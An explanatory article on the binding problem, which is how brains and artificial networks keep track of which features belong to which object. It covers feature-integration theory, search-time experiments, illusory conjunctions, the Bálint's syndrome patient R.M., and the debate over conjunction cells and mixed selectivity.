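# The binding problem: how brains and artificial systems keep each object's features together

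## Why representing several things at once creates a binding problem

The binding problem is the problem of how a brain or an artificial system represents which features belong to which object when it represents several objects at once. A feature is a property that the system can register separately from other properties, such as red, square or moving left. Features that belong to one object, such as the colour and shape of a red square, form a conjunction. Binding means representing that features belong to the same object, and a binding error occurs when the system registers a feature correctly but assigns it to the wrong object. Neuroscientists, psychologists, philosophers and machine learning researchers all use the term, but they do not always mean the same thing by it.

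A system of four units is enough to produce the binding problem. One unit becomes active whenever something red is in view, and the other three respond in the same way to blue things, squares and circles, respectively. A red square and a blue circle shown together activate all four units, and so do a blue square and a red circle. Because the system's state is identical in both cases, any later stage that receives only the output of these units must treat the two scenes alike.

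The activity of the units can be written as a list in the order red, blue, square, circle. A red square alone gives (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue circle alone gives (0, 1, 0, 1), which add up to (1, 1, 1, 1). A blue square (0, 1, 1, 0) and a red circle (1, 0, 0, 1) give the same total, so the total doesn't show which pair is present. Units that respond by degrees have the same problem if both objects drive them equally strongly. The problem doesn't arise with a single object, because if only one thing is in view and the units for red and square are active, that thing is a red square.

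The missing information about which features belong together can be measured in bits. Suppose *n* objects are in view and no two share a colour or a shape. The units then supply a list of *n* colours and a list of *n* shapes. The first colour could go with any of the *n* shapes, the next with any of the remaining *n* − 1, and so on, which makes *n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1 possible pairings. If all are equally likely, picking out the right one takes log₂(*n*!) bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with even odds. One object allows only 1 pairing, so no information is lost. Two objects allow 2 pairings, a loss of 1 bit. Four allow 24, a loss of about 4.6 bits, and six allow 720, a loss of about 9.5 bits.

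The ambiguity grows with the number of kinds of feature. Velik (2012), in *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts*, uses a network of six neurons, two for colour, two for shape and two for upper or lower position. When a yellow triangle appears above a blue square, all six become active. Even given that there are two objects, four different scenes fit this state, because swapping the colours, the positions or both between the shapes leaves the same neurons active. In general, *n* objects with *m* kinds of feature allow (*n*!)<sup>*m* − 1</sup> scenes. For six objects, each with a colour, a shape and a position, identifying the correct scene would take about 19 bits of further information.

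These figures assume that the system knows how many objects there are, but three or four objects could activate the four units just as well as two. Shared features, however, reduce the ambiguity. If two of four objects are red and two are blue, and two are squares and two are circles, only three combinations are possible instead of 24, because the number of red squares (none, one or two) determines the rest. Familiarity also helps, because someone who knows that a lemon and a tomato are on the table, and that one is yellow and the other red, is unlikely to confuse which is which.

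### Why a system would register features separately

One remedy is to give each combination of features its own unit. A unit for red squares and another for red circles would distinguish the two scenes. The standard objection is that the possible combinations soon outnumber the available neurons. Some researchers, however, hold that vision never needs so many and that the binding problem is an artefact of how theorists have described the brain.

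Another reason to represent features separately is generalisation. If a unit responds to a triangle anywhere in view, whatever the system learns about triangles in one place applies everywhere. But the unit does this by discarding the triangle's position. Christoph von der Malsburg traces the binding problem to this trade-off in *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*, a review of the theoretical work. If a visual system generalises over position for each feature independently, it loses the information about where the features were relative to one another. This can affect even the parts of a single figure. A T and an L each consist of one horizontal and one vertical bar, so a system that registers only the presence of the bars cannot tell the letters apart.

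The brain has a similar division of labour. Neurons signal by firing brief electrical pulses, and a neuron's firing rate is the number of pulses it produces per second. A neuron in the visual system typically responds to stimuli within a limited part of the visual field, called its receptive field, and fires faster when a feature it is tuned to appears there. *Solving the binding problem* (Roelfsema, 2023) describes a hierarchy of areas whose neurons are tuned to different features. Neurons at low levels, including the primary visual cortex (V1), respond to simple local features such as a line's orientation, depth and colour. Neurons in area V4 respond to colours and fragments of shapes, and those in area MT respond to the direction of motion. In higher areas, some neurons respond to categories of object and some to particular individuals. A red ball rolling to the left therefore changes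 the firing of many neurons in several areas.

The separation is only partial. V4 processes colour and shape together, and Roelfsema points out that many neurons in the visual cortex respond to conjunctions, such as lines that are both red and vertical. The ambiguity depends on whether the activity carries anything that ties one feature to another, not on the distance between areas. The four units of the example would fail to distinguish the two scenes even if they sat side by side, while a brain with its colour and motion areas far apart would have no trouble with a lone red ball. At early levels, neurons cover small regions, so a shared location can link features. The difficulty arises at later stages, where neurons respond over larger regions and that link is partly lost.

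People's errors show that the brain can register the right features but assign them to the wrong objects. Roelfsema recounts a classic experiment in which participants briefly saw coloured letters while they also had to report two digits. After seeing a blue T and a brown R, some of them reported a brown T. Psychologists call this kind of binding error in perception an illusory conjunction. Artificial systems make similar mistakes. When Roelfsema asked DALL·E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, for a blue zebra, a green tree and a red giraffe, it produced a red zebra and a blue giraffe.

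### Early history

The example of the four units comes from the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, who devised the perceptron, a network of simple signalling units with adjustable connections, as a model of the brain. In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1961) describes an experiment with squares and triangles of equal area that can appear anywhere on an artificial retina. Two response units learn to distinguish triangles from squares, and two others learn to distinguish the top half of the field from the bottom half. The test then presents a triangle at the top together with a square at the bottom. A perceptron in which signals run only forward, from the retina through a middle layer to the responses, may well report a mixture, such as the shape of one figure and the position of the other.

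To solve this, Rosenblatt added connections from the response units back to the middle layer, with a randomly chosen half excitatory and the rest inhibitory. Suppose the shape units settle on "triangle". Their feedback changes which middle-layer units are active, and the new set overlaps most with the units that training had strengthened for a triangle at the top. Those units push the position response towards "top". The network should therefore answer "triangle, top" or "square, bottom", and never "triangle, bottom". Which figure prevails depends on chance, for example momentary noise or which figure received more training. Rosenblatt also expected that a spoken word such as "triangle" could determine the outcome if the network had learned to give the same response to the word as to the shape.

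This was a prediction from a qualitative argument. The network avoids the confusion by representing one figure consistently and leaving out the other, so it never represents both figures and their positions at the same time.

Von der Malsburg's later retelling turns the four response units into four detectors and adds an output neuron that should fire when a square is in the upper half of the field. The natural wiring makes this neuron fire whenever the detectors for "square" and "upper" are both active. This works for one figure but fails when a triangle is in the upper half and a square is in the lower half. The square activates the "square" detector and the triangle activates the "upper" detector, so the output neuron fires even though there is no square in the upper half.

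According to Velik, Legéndy, Milner (in 1974) and von der Malsburg independently proposed that neurons might mark the features of one object by firing at the same time. In 1980, Treisman and Gelade proposed what became feature-integration theory, which holds that focused attention joins features that vision has first coded separately. Von der Malsburg stated the problem in its most general form in *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function* (1981). He argued that the accepted theory of the brain could not express relations between active cells, such as the fact that two of them represent parts of the same object. He proposed that correlations in the timing of cells' signals make synapses, the junctions between neurons, switch rapidly between conducting and non-conducting states.

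The phrase "superposition catastrophe" comes from a chapter that von der Malsburg published in 1987. It describes what happens in the sum (1, 1, 1, 1) above, where the patterns of active cells for several objects fuse into one and the original patterns cannot be recovered. Adding more feature cells does not prevent this, because a network with a thousand colours and a thousand shapes still cannot tell whether two objects have exchanged colours. Von der Malsburg thought the fusion also harmed learning. If the brain strengthens connections between all neurons that are active together, seeing the red square and the blue circle ties red to circles as readily as to squares, and it takes many further examples to undo the false association. He hoped that a mechanism that first sorted the active cells by object would allow learning from far fewer examples, and he could point to early models that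 learned patterns from a single presentation.

### Five questions under one name

Von der Malsburg notes that the word "binding" comes from logic, where binding a variable means temporarily giving it a value. The term now covers at least five questions, and answering one does not necessarily answer the others.

One question, called segmentation, is which parts of an image form a single object. The Gestalt psychologists studied it long before anyone spoke of binding, through grouping principles such as proximity, similarity and movement in a common direction. Rosenblatt devoted a chapter to it, calling it figural unity, and considered relative motion the most powerful cue, ahead of depth, surface texture or colour, outlines and familiarity. The chapter describes films that Gibson made of talcum powder scattered on two glass plates, one behind the other. While the plates are still or move together,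 viewers cannot tell them apart. As soon as the plates move differently, viewers see two distinct planes of powder. Rosenblatt had no solution and called the problem "one of the most severe challenges to all theories of brain mechanisms".

The four units raise the question of which features belong to which object. This question is distinct from segmentation, although the two often go together and, by von der Malsburg's account, many researchers treat them as identical. A system could outline a square and a circle perfectly and still attach red to the wrong outline if it recorded colour separately, without location. A mechanism for this kind of binding also has to work on combinations that are new to the system. Von der Malsburg says it should form new groupings for each scene, store them, retrieve them later, and keep neurons from responding to false conjunctions, such as the upper square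 in the example.

Objects also persist over time, so an observer has to recognize the same object at different moments. When a car passes behind a bus and a car comes out on the other side, the observer has to decide whether it is the same car, even if the light on it has changed or the driver has switched on the headlights. Grouping features correctly at each moment is not enough to decide this, because it does not establish that the car seen earlier is the car seen later.

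Language and reasoning require binding roles to their fillers. "Mary loves John" and "John loves Mary" contain the same two people and the same relation, and differ only in who loves whom. A system that represented only the presence of Mary, John and loving would have the same ambiguity as the four units, again with *n*! possible ways to assign *n* people to *n* distinct roles. Location in space can't resolve this ambiguity because a role is not a place in the visual field.

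The remaining question is why a person who sees a red square beside a blue circle while hearing a tune seems to have one unified experience of all of this. Definitions of the binding problem often mix this question with the others. Velik asks how the brain merges information from millions of receptors into a unified percept, which would be a reasonable question even if the world held only one object. Roelfsema also begins with unified perception but then states that the problem occurs if there are multiple objects, a restriction that makes sense only for the question of how features are assigned to objects.

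Segmentation, feature assignment, persistence and role filling are all problems about information. For each, we can specify what a system must record, count the alternatives it must exclude, and test it by asking which colour the square had or who loves whom. The unity of experience is different because a system could pass every such test without our knowing whether it had any experience at all, let alone a unified one.

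## Binding by attending to one place at a time: feature-integration theory

Two objects rarely occupy the same place, so a visual system that has registered red, blue, a square and a circle could work out which colour goes with which shape by checking one place at a time. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that people do this by focusing attention on each place in turn.

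### Feature maps and the master map

The theory divides vision into two stages. In the first, the visual system analyses the whole scene at once, automatically and without attention, and registers which features are present along dimensions such as colour, orientation and direction of movement. In Treisman's later versions of the theory, each feature has its own map of the visual field, and activity anywhere in the map for red means that something red is in view. A separate master map of locations marks where things are but not what they are.

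In the second stage, attention selects one location on the master map. Each location links to the feature maps, so attention picks out the features at that location, and the visual system joins them into one object. Attention then moves to the next location.

In the example with four units for red, blue, square and circle, attending to the place of the red square leaves only the red and square units active, giving (1, 0, 1, 0). Attending to the place of the blue circle gives (0, 1, 0, 1). Taking one object at a time removes the ambiguity but takes longer. Attention can reach every object in turn, unlike Rosenblatt's network, which settled on one figure by chance.

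Treisman and Gelade held that the visual system joins even unattended features before the person becomes aware of them, so people do not see colourless shapes wherever they are not attending. Without attention, the visual system relies on expectation or, failing that, joins features at random. Expectation makes even an inattentive person unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky. In a later experiment of Treisman's, participants who expected to see a carrot, a lake and a tyre did not swap the colours of an orange triangle, a blue oval and a black ring.

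Some properties may not need attention to join them. Treisman and Gelade call these properties integral and the ones that need attention separable, and they admit that no one can tell in advance which are which. This invites circular reasoning, since a defender of the theory could declare any two features integral as soon as people turned out to combine them without attention. To guard against this, they derived several independent predictions and required the same pairs of features to behave as separable in all of them.

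### Search times

The best known of these predictions concerns visual search, in which a person looks for a target among other items, called distractors, and presses one key if it is there and another if it is not. Response time often fits a straight line:

RT = *a* + *bN*

Here *N* is the number of items on display. The intercept *a* is the time taken by everything that doesn't depend on *N*, such as pressing the key. The slope *b* is the extra time for each added item, usually in milliseconds (ms).

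If a single feature defines the target, a person only has to register activity in the map for that feature, so the slope *b* should be close to zero. If a conjunction defines it, every feature of the target also occurs among the distractors, so activity in the maps can't show whether the target is present. The person has to attend to the items one at a time. Suppose each item takes *c* milliseconds. When the target is absent, the person must check all *N* items, which takes *cN* milliseconds, so the slope is *c*. When the target is present, the person can stop on finding it, after (*N* + 1)/2 items on average, so the slope is *c*/2. The theory therefore predicts that search time for conjunctions rises steeply with the number of items, and twice as steeply when the target is absent as when it is present.

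Treisman and Gelade tested this with cards showing 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters. The distractors were always brown Ts and green Xs. In the conjunction condition, six participants looked for a green T. In the feature condition, they looked for either a blue letter or an S, so they had to monitor both colour and shape but didn't have to check how the two were combined. A second experiment varied how easily participants could tell the colours and shapes apart.

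| Target | Slope, target present (ms per item) | Slope, target absent (ms per item) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue letter or S (single feature) | 3.1 | 25.1 | 0.12 |
| Green T among brown Ts and green Xs | 28.7 | 67.1 | 0.43 |
| Red O among green Os and red Ns (easy to tell apart) | 20.5 | 39.5 | 0.52 |
| Green T among blue Ts and green Xs (hard to tell apart) | 55.1 | 92.4 | 0.60 |

According to the fitted lines, participants took about 1.26 seconds to find the green T among 30 letters and about 0.54 seconds to find the blue letter or the S. The difference disappeared when the card held a single letter. Participants then confirmed a green T in 422 ms, an S in 426 ms and a blue letter in 446 ms. A general difficulty with conjunctions should have slowed responses to the single green T too, even though a lone object poses no binding problem. The slope of 25.1 ms per letter when there was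 no blue letter or S fits the theory less well. Treisman and Gelade suggest that when nothing stands out, people tend to scan the display before answering no.

A green T resembles every distractor in one respect, while a blue T resembles only half of them, so similarity alone might explain why search for the green T was slow. To check this, Treisman and Gelade had participants look for a medium-sized ellipse among smaller and larger ones. This target also resembled both kinds of distractor, but size alone defined it. Search was slower than for the coloured letters, sometimes taking 3 seconds, but the times did not rise in a straight line, so difficulty alone does not produce the item-by-item pattern.

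Another prediction is that a person cannot identify a conjunction without knowing where it is, because attention had to go there to form it, but can identify a single feature without knowing its location. Princeton University's *A Feature Integration Theory of Attention*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces the results of two experiments in which participants reported which of two possible targets had appeared and where. When participants placed a conjunction far from its true position, they identified it correctly 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, compared with 68% for single features. The conjunctions had stayed on view for longer, to equalise overall accuracy, so Treisman and Gelade repeated the test with equal viewing times and obtained 45% for conjunctions and 75% for single features. Equal viewing times made the conjunctions harder overall, so neither experiment matched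 both viewing time and accuracy, but both produced the same pattern of results.

### Guided search and the effect of practice

Straight lines with a two-to-one ratio are limited evidence for item-by-item search, because response times can rise in the same way if the visual system processes all items at once but divides a fixed capacity among them. Each added item then slows the processing of the others. Pashler (1987) pointed out two further problems with the range of display sizes. Cards with dozens of items encourage people to move their eyes, so the slopes may include time for eye movements as well as shifts of attention. Sizes of 1, 5 and 15 also provide little information about search in small displays.

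Later experiments also found conjunction searches that were much faster than the theory allows. To explain them, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe proposed guided search, a model that keeps the two stages but lets the first direct the second. In the search for a green T, about half the distractors are green, so a person who restricts attention to green items has 15 to check instead of 30, and the slope halves. Shape can also help. If the map for green and the map for T both send a signal to each location where they are active, the target's location receives two signals and every distractor's location receives one. Attention then visits locations in order of signal strength. It would go straight to the target if the signals were perfect, but noise causes some distractors to outrank the target, and more of them do so in larger displays.

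Guided search replaces the sharp division between parallel and serial search with a continuum that depends on how clear the signals are. It leaves feature-integration theory's account of binding largely intact, because the sum of two separate signals indicates only where a green T is likely to be, and attention still has to confirm that one is there.

Treisman and Gelade considered whether people might, with practice, develop a single detector for green Ts, which would make attention unnecessary. Two of their participants completed 13 blocks of conjunction search, or 1,664 trials. They became faster over the first seven blocks, but their search times still rose linearly with the number of items. Treisman and Gelade concluded that forming such a detector for colour and shape is difficult and perhaps impossible. However, in a talk for a symposium on binding (Taylor and Karakose-Akbiyik, 2026,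 *Reimagining the binding problem(s) for the 21st century*), Peter Tse and colleagues report that practice flattened participants' search slopes until looking for a conjunction resembled looking for a single feature.

Participants' learning carried over to new locations, sizes and orientations, and even to conjunctions they had not practised. A new detector for green Ts would not help anyone find a red O, so the transfer suggests that at least part of the gain comes from something more general, perhaps better use of feature signals to guide attention. This would fit guided search. But practice may also change how the visual system codes combinations, in which case the flat slopes would count against the claim that only single features are available before attention.

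### Are illusory conjunctions real?

Search times reveal binding only indirectly. If attention joins features, people who cannot attend to each object should sometimes join the wrong ones. Treisman and Schmidt set out to produce such errors in 1982. *Intrusions into the shadow of attention* (Henderson and McClelland, 2020) describes one of their designs. Four shapes, each a different colour, appeared in two rows with a black digit on either side. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, large or small, and filled or hollow. The display lasted about a fifth of a second, and then a cue marked where one of the shapes had been. Participants had to report the digits first, as their main task, and then describe the cued shape. The digits were meant to keep attention spread over the whole area.

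On 18% of trials, participants described a shape that combined features of two different shapes. When other displays had a row of coloured letters between the digits, participants also exchanged features that were on display far more often than they reported features that were not, according to lecture slides from Princeton University. The rate of these errors depends heavily on the conditions, and is as high as 30% of trials in some laboratory settings, according to a research grant summary on Grantome.

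Someone who misses a letter's colour and guesses will sometimes name another letter's colour by chance. Henderson and McClelland show how to correct for this. Their displays contained two letters in different colours, chosen from four. A participant who guesses will name each of the four colours a quarter of the time, so guessing should produce the other letter's colour half as often as a colour that was not on display. If someone named the other letter's colour on 12% of trials and an absent colour on 8%, guessing would account for 4 of the 12 percentage points, and the remaining 8 would be illusory conjunctions.

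The correction assumes that people guess evenly among the four colours. Someone who remembers seeing blue, but not where, might prefer blue when guessing, which would inflate the count without any false perception. Ashby, Prinzmetal, Ivry and Maddox (1996) therefore built models with separate probabilities for identifying the letter, identifying the colour, binding them correctly and guessing. Binding errors remained, but in the best-fitting model they arose from uncertainty about where each feature was. In that model, features have approximate positions, and nearby objects exchange them more often than distant ones. Treisman and Gelade had instead described features as floating free.

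Reuther and colleagues (2019), in *The eye that binds*, offer a different reason to doubt that guessing explains everything. Their participants reported the colours and identities of two letters. They tended to start with the left letter, and were more accurate and more confident about it. If exchanges came from guessing under uncertainty, they should have been rarer on the left, but they were more common there. Most participants also made more conjunction errors than other errors, although individuals differed widely.

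Memory may also contribute to these errors, because participants usually name the digits before the coloured object and may mix up the features while they wait. Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory conjunctions*, objected that when Treisman and Schmidt compared divided with focused attention, they also changed how long the display lasted, how certain participants were of the target's location and how soon they could report it. Henderson and McClelland tested the effect of delay by having participants report the letter before the digits. The illusory conjunctions disappeared, which seemed to support the memory explanation, but participants who know that they will report the letter first may also pay more attention to it. In a further experiment, participants learned the order from a cue that appeared only after the display had gone. The errors became rarer when the letter came first but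 did not disappear, so memory can explain only some of them.

Henderson and McClelland also think that researchers have treated two kinds of error as one. Most published illusory conjunctions occurred between objects close to each other, and these may come from crowding. Crowding is the difficulty of identifying an object away from the centre of gaze when other objects are nearby, within about 40 to 70% of the object's distance from the centre of gaze. Crowding errors occur without a second task and with long exposures. They show that vision has limited spatial resolution away from the centre of gaze, which is compatible with feature-integration theory but gives little support to its claim about attention.

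Errors between distant objects are rarer and need a second task, a brief display and usually a mask (a pattern shown after the display to cut short its processing). In 1989, Cohen and Ivry found that these errors occurred mainly when both letters lay between the two digits. The theory predicts this if attention is a spotlight that covers the digits and everything between them. Henderson and McClelland repeated the experiment and found that errors were common when the target lay close to a digit, on the side nearer the centre of gaze. The other letter's position made hardly any difference. They propose that attention to a digit casts a "shadow" towards the centre of gaze. The visual system processes a letter in the shadow poorly and fills in its colour from elsewhere. On this account, inattention still causes the error, but the spotlight does not determine which features can combine.

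Even full attention may not be enough to link features. Rangelov and Zeki (2014), in *Non-binding relationship between visual features*, asked participants for the colour and orientation of a single bar and compared several models of the answers. In the strong-binding model, a person registers both features with probability *z* and otherwise registers neither. In the independent model, a person registers colour with probability *y* and orientation with probability *x*, so they register both with probability *xy*, and success with one does not predict success with the other. The results favoured the independent model, which shows that people can miss one feature of an attended object and register another. This counts against the view that attention always binds an object's features, but with only one bar in view, participants could not confuse its features with those of another object.

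Attention selects a moment as well as a place. In experiments with rapid sequences, people sometimes report a distractor that appeared just before or after the target. *Attention and feature binding in the temporal domain* reports that participants who gave a distractor's identity were also more likely to give its colour. Mistimed attention therefore tends to pick up the features of one wrong object together, as expected if attention binds whatever features are present at the moment of selection.

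### Patient R.M.

Brain damage allows a test without brief displays. If binding requires a map of locations, a person who loses that map should make binding errors even with plenty of time. Bálint's syndrome comes close to such a loss. Chechlacz and Humphreys (2014), in *The enigma of Bálint's syndrome*, trace it to a patient whom the Hungarian physician Rezső Bálint described in 1909. The patient had damage to both parietal lobes, which lie towards the upper back of the brain. People with the syndrome have difficulty seeing more than one object at a time and miss when they reach for things.

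R.M. had two strokes, the first in 1991 at age 54, which damaged this region on both sides. He said things like "the color is floating off to one side", according to UC Davis' *Patient Reveals Clues to How Brain 'Binds' Images Together*. Shown a red X and a yellow O, he might report a yellow X. Friedman-Hill, Robertson and Treisman tested him in 1995 with pairs of coloured letters. Although he could look for up to ten seconds, he gave one letter the colour of the other on 23% of trials. Treisman and Schmidt's healthy participants made their errors on displays that lasted 0.2 seconds.

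His other difficulties also fit the theory. Treccani (2018), in *The Neuropsychology of Feature Binding and Conscious Perception*, notes that R.M. could not say where objects were even while he stared at them, but could still recognise features such as colour fairly well. He could search for a single feature to some extent, but found it very hard to search for a conjunction of features. He also often combined the shape of one moving letter with the motion of another, and even when he matched two features correctly, he could get the third wrong.

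Guessing and forgetting might still play some part. Another patient with the syndrome, G.K., made illusory conjunctions even in his fastest responses, and with short exposures he was certain that they were correct. He made more of them when he took longer to respond, and with longer exposures he made more errors that he was unsure about. Some of the errors therefore seem to arise during perception and others afterward.

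A further experiment with R.M. complicates the claim that he could not bind. *A world unglued*, a review of research on patients who see only one object at a time, describes how Wojciulik and Kanwisher showed him two words, one coloured and one white, and asked him to identify the coloured one. He performed at chance. But in a task that did not require him to report the pairing, his response times depended on which word was coloured. Some part of his visual system had matched the colour to the right word, but he could not use that match to identify the word. Parietal damage may thus block access to bindings, or their use in a report, without preventing all of them from forming. The original theory, in which features remain unrelated until attention joins them, does not obviously explain this result.

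### Correct and incorrect binding in the healthy brain

In the symposium by Taylor and Karakose-Akbiyik, Ana Chica and colleagues present two studies that compare brain activity when a person binds features correctly with activity when the same person binds them incorrectly. The features on display can be the same in both cases, which is an advantage over most imaging studies. One study used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, and the other used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp.

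When participants bound features correctly, many regions were more active, and the occipital lobe, where visual processing in the cortex begins, was more closely coupled with the parietal and frontal lobes. When they bound features incorrectly, this coupling was weaker and early responses in V1 and the neighbouring area V2 were stronger. The pattern is consistent with a theory in which early areas register features and parietal areas help to assign them. In the EEG, alpha and beta rhythms (roughly 8 to 12 and 13 to 30 cycles a second) were stronger when participants bound features correctly. Chica and colleagues connect these rhythms with preparation before the display appears, suppression of distractors and how reliably the cortex represents what is there. The difference could therefore reflect how well people were attending rather than the joining of features. R.M.'s case provides evidence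 about cause that these correlations lack, because the errors followed damage to the parietal lobes.

None of this explains why location should be the property that ties the others together. A system could in principle keep a master map of colours, select red, and collect the shape and position that go with it. Anne Sereno and Zhixian Han tested such alternatives in artificial neural networks that had to recognise several objects, each with an identity, a luminance (brightness), an orientation and a location. They used each attribute in turn as the map that constrained the pairings. When the attributes were independent, location was always the best choice. Sereno and Han had earlier found that networks with separate pathways for identity and location learned faster and more accurately than networks with one pathway, and that the advantage grew with the number of objects. Separate processing,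 which creates the need for binding, may therefore also make the remaining problem easier.

Location probably has an advantage because a good key must differ from object to object. Two objects can easily both be red or both be upright, but two opaque objects cannot fill the same part of the visual field. Transparent objects can, so attention to one region of Gibson's powdered glass plates would have taken in the grains on both. To keep the plates separate, attention has to follow something other than location, such as shared motion or a whole object.

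## Cells tuned to combinations, and the dispute over whether vision needs binding

Binding would depend less on attention if single neurons responded to combinations of features. Suppose one neuron fires only for a red vertical bar, and three others fire only for red horizontal, blue vertical and blue horizontal bars respectively. A red vertical bar beside a blue horizontal one activates two of these neurons, and if the bars swap colours, the other two fire instead. Neuroscientists call such neurons conjunction cells. According to convergence theory, the brain binds features by sending the signals for separate features to these cells.

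### The cost of a cell for every combination

If objects vary in *d* kinds of feature and each kind has *v* possible values, a system that registers features separately needs *dv* units. A system with a conjunction cell for every complete combination needs *v*<sup>*d*</sup>. With two colours and two orientations, both numbers are four, so the difference doesn't show in such a small example. With eight kinds of feature and ten values of each, the separate code needs 80 units and the conjunction code needs 100 million. Repeating the full set of conjunction cells at each of 1,000 places would take 100 billion, more than the roughly 86 billion neurons in the human brain. This growth is called the combinatorial explosion.

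A system also could not have learned such a cell for a combination it has never encountered, yet people can see a purple banana the first time they come across one. And whatever the system learns about red vertical bars would stay with one cell instead of generalising to other combinations, as it could if features were represented separately.

Dedicated cells are more plausible for a limited set of familiar combinations. In *Beyond binding*, Scholte and de Haan (2025) credit convergence theory with correctly predicting that people bind familiar combinations faster than unfamiliar ones.

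### Sharing neurons between combinations

A code needs fewer units if each unit represents a small group of features, such as red with square, red with large, or large with square. For groups of *k* features, the number of units is the number of ways to choose *k* kinds of feature out of *d*, multiplied by *v*<sup>*k*</sup>. Eight kinds of feature with ten values each form 28 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of values, so a code for pairs needs 2,800 units.

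The code for pairs always distinguishes different scenes of two or three objects if each unit's activity shows how many objects match it, but it can fail with four. Suppose one scene contains a large red square, a large blue circle, a small red circle and a small blue square. Another contains a large red circle, a large blue square, a small red square and a small blue circle. Each scene has exactly one object that is large and red, one that is red and square, one that is small and a circle, and so on through all twelve pairs. Each unit therefore responds equally to both scenes, even though the scenes share no object.

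Splitting the scenes by size explains why it takes four. Among the large objects alone, the code must fail to show which colour goes with which shape, and that requires at least two objects. The same holds for the small ones. Each extra feature in the group doubles the minimum again, so a code for groups of *k* features can first fail at 2<sup>*k*</sup> objects. With eight kinds of feature and ten values of each, the costs are:

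| Features per unit | Units needed | Fewest objects the code can confuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 2 |
| 2 | 2,800 | 4 |
| 3 | 56,000 | 8 |
| 4 | 700,000 | 16 |
| 8 (complete combination) | 100,000,000 | none |

Units tuned to small groups of features can therefore prevent many binding errors, with far fewer units than it would take to cover every full combination. Cer and O'Reilly, in *Neural Mechanisms of Binding in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, propose that the rear part of the cortex uses such a code, with broadly tuned, overlapping units for low-order conjunctions. A unit for red squares responds to both large and small ones, so the code still generalises to new objects. In their account, the brain acquires these units slowly, through experience.

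Many neurons respond to several kinds of feature and to their combinations, a property called mixed selectivity. Each combination then corresponds to a pattern of activity across a population, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. In principle, 27 neurons that are each either on or off can form about 134 million patterns, enough to give each of the 100 million combinations its own.

A second object causes a problem because its pattern adds to the first. Each of the 27 neurons may respond to neither object, to one or to both, which allows 3<sup>27</sup>, or about 7.6 trillion, states. But there are about 5,000 trillion possible pairs of objects, so on average more than 600 pairs share each state. Six more neurons would provide enough states in principle, but the code would work only if every pair produced a different state and noise never altered a response. Real populations are far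 larger and can keep several objects apart, but each added object reduces their spare capacity.

Mixed selectivity helps with binding only if the neuron responds to the combination itself. Suppose a neuron adds 10 pulses a second for anything red and 5 for any square. The total is 15 both for a red square with a blue circle (15 + 0) and for a red circle with a blue square (10 + 5), so the neuron's response cannot distinguish the two scenes, even though it depends on both colour and shape. If the neuron adds another 5 pulses a second when red and square occur in the same object, the totals become 20 and 15. Evidence that neurons respond to several features therefore does not establish whether they bind them, and much of the dispute over binding is about this distinction.

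### Is the problem an artefact?

In 2012, the psychologist Vincent Di Lollo called the feature-binding problem ill-posed. He objected to its premise that vision codes features in separate modules and then has to put them together, because many neurons code several features jointly. Wolfe (2012) replied in *The binding problem lives on*, which appeared in the same issue of the journal, along with Di Lollo's response. Any view like Di Lollo's has to explain the behaviour that led psychologists to the problem. If vision joined colour and shape from the start, it is hard to see why people would search for a green T item by item, or give one letter the colour of another.

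Scholte and de Haan revived the argument with more evidence. They think the binding problem may result from how theorists have divided up the visual cortex, with colour in V4 and motion in MT. They propose instead that visual areas represent patterns of features that naturally occur together. An apple's ripe colour, round shape and smooth texture would drive overlapping populations of neurons, so no later step would be needed to join them.

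Part of their case comes from recordings. In early studies, researchers looked for direction tuning in MT and colour tuning in V4, found both, and seldom tested for anything else. Imaging of ferret visual cortex later showed that different combinations of a line's orientation, length, direction and speed activated the same populations of neurons. This is evidence against the idea that each neuron handles one feature, but it is poor evidence that there is no binding problem, because an identical response to two combinations cannot distinguish them.

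Brain imaging shows a similar mixture. V5, the human counterpart of MT, responds strongly to motion and to changes between red and green, but only weakly to changes between blue and yellow. Scholte and de Haan also reconsidered the cases of patients whom textbooks present as having lost a single visual ability. L.M., the best known case of motion blindness, could still see slow movement and had trouble with some two-dimensional shapes. M.S., a standard case of colour blindness from brain damage, also had difficulty recognising objects and faces and telling textures apart.

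Their largest body of evidence is a study of more than 300 stroke patients that tested eight features, including colour, shape, motion and texture, separately in each half of the visual field. It found no consistent link between trouble with a feature and damage to a particular region, not even between colour and V4 or motion and MT. The method could detect effects, since it linked damage in V1 and V2 to blindness in part of the visual field. Arnold (2026), in *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, points out that the same study tied selective motion deficits to damage in two places, the right temporo-parietal junction and the right lateral occipital cortex. That conflicts with the broad claim that no such links exist, although textbooks predict neither link.

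A patient may also be able to report some features of an object but not others. In the symposium by Taylor and Karakose-Akbiyik, Karakose-Akbiyik and Alfonso Caramazza describe D.H., who has neglect, a disorder of attention to one side of space or of objects. D.H. can report the colour, orientation and location of shapes on the left half of an object but is unaware of the shapes themselves. But lesions mainly provide evidence about where the brain processes features and which of them a patient can report, and little about whether healthy neurons code a combination or its parts.

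The remaining argument draws on deep neural networks, which learn to recognise objects by passing images through many layers of units. Scholte and de Haan hold that these networks never separate features and so have nothing to rejoin. The networks' later layers contain units for complex combinations, and the combinatorial explosion does not occur, probably because natural images contain only a small part of the possible combinations. But such units are a solution to the binding problem, at least for the combinations the network has learned, so they do not show that the problem never arose. Scholte and de Haan say it is still an open question how networks avoid the explosion while generalising to new situations.

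It is also unclear how much networks reveal about brains. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that as deep networks reach or pass human accuracy, their match to primate vision has stopped improving on three benchmarks and in some cases has worsened. They suggest that the networks may use visual strategies that primates do not. Vision models also make binding errors.

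### Natural and arbitrary combinations

Scholte and de Haan attribute illusory conjunctions, such as reporting a blue circle after seeing a red circle and a blue square, to the laboratory displays that produce them. These displays combine colours and shapes arbitrarily and show them only for a moment, which removes the regularities that vision normally relies on.

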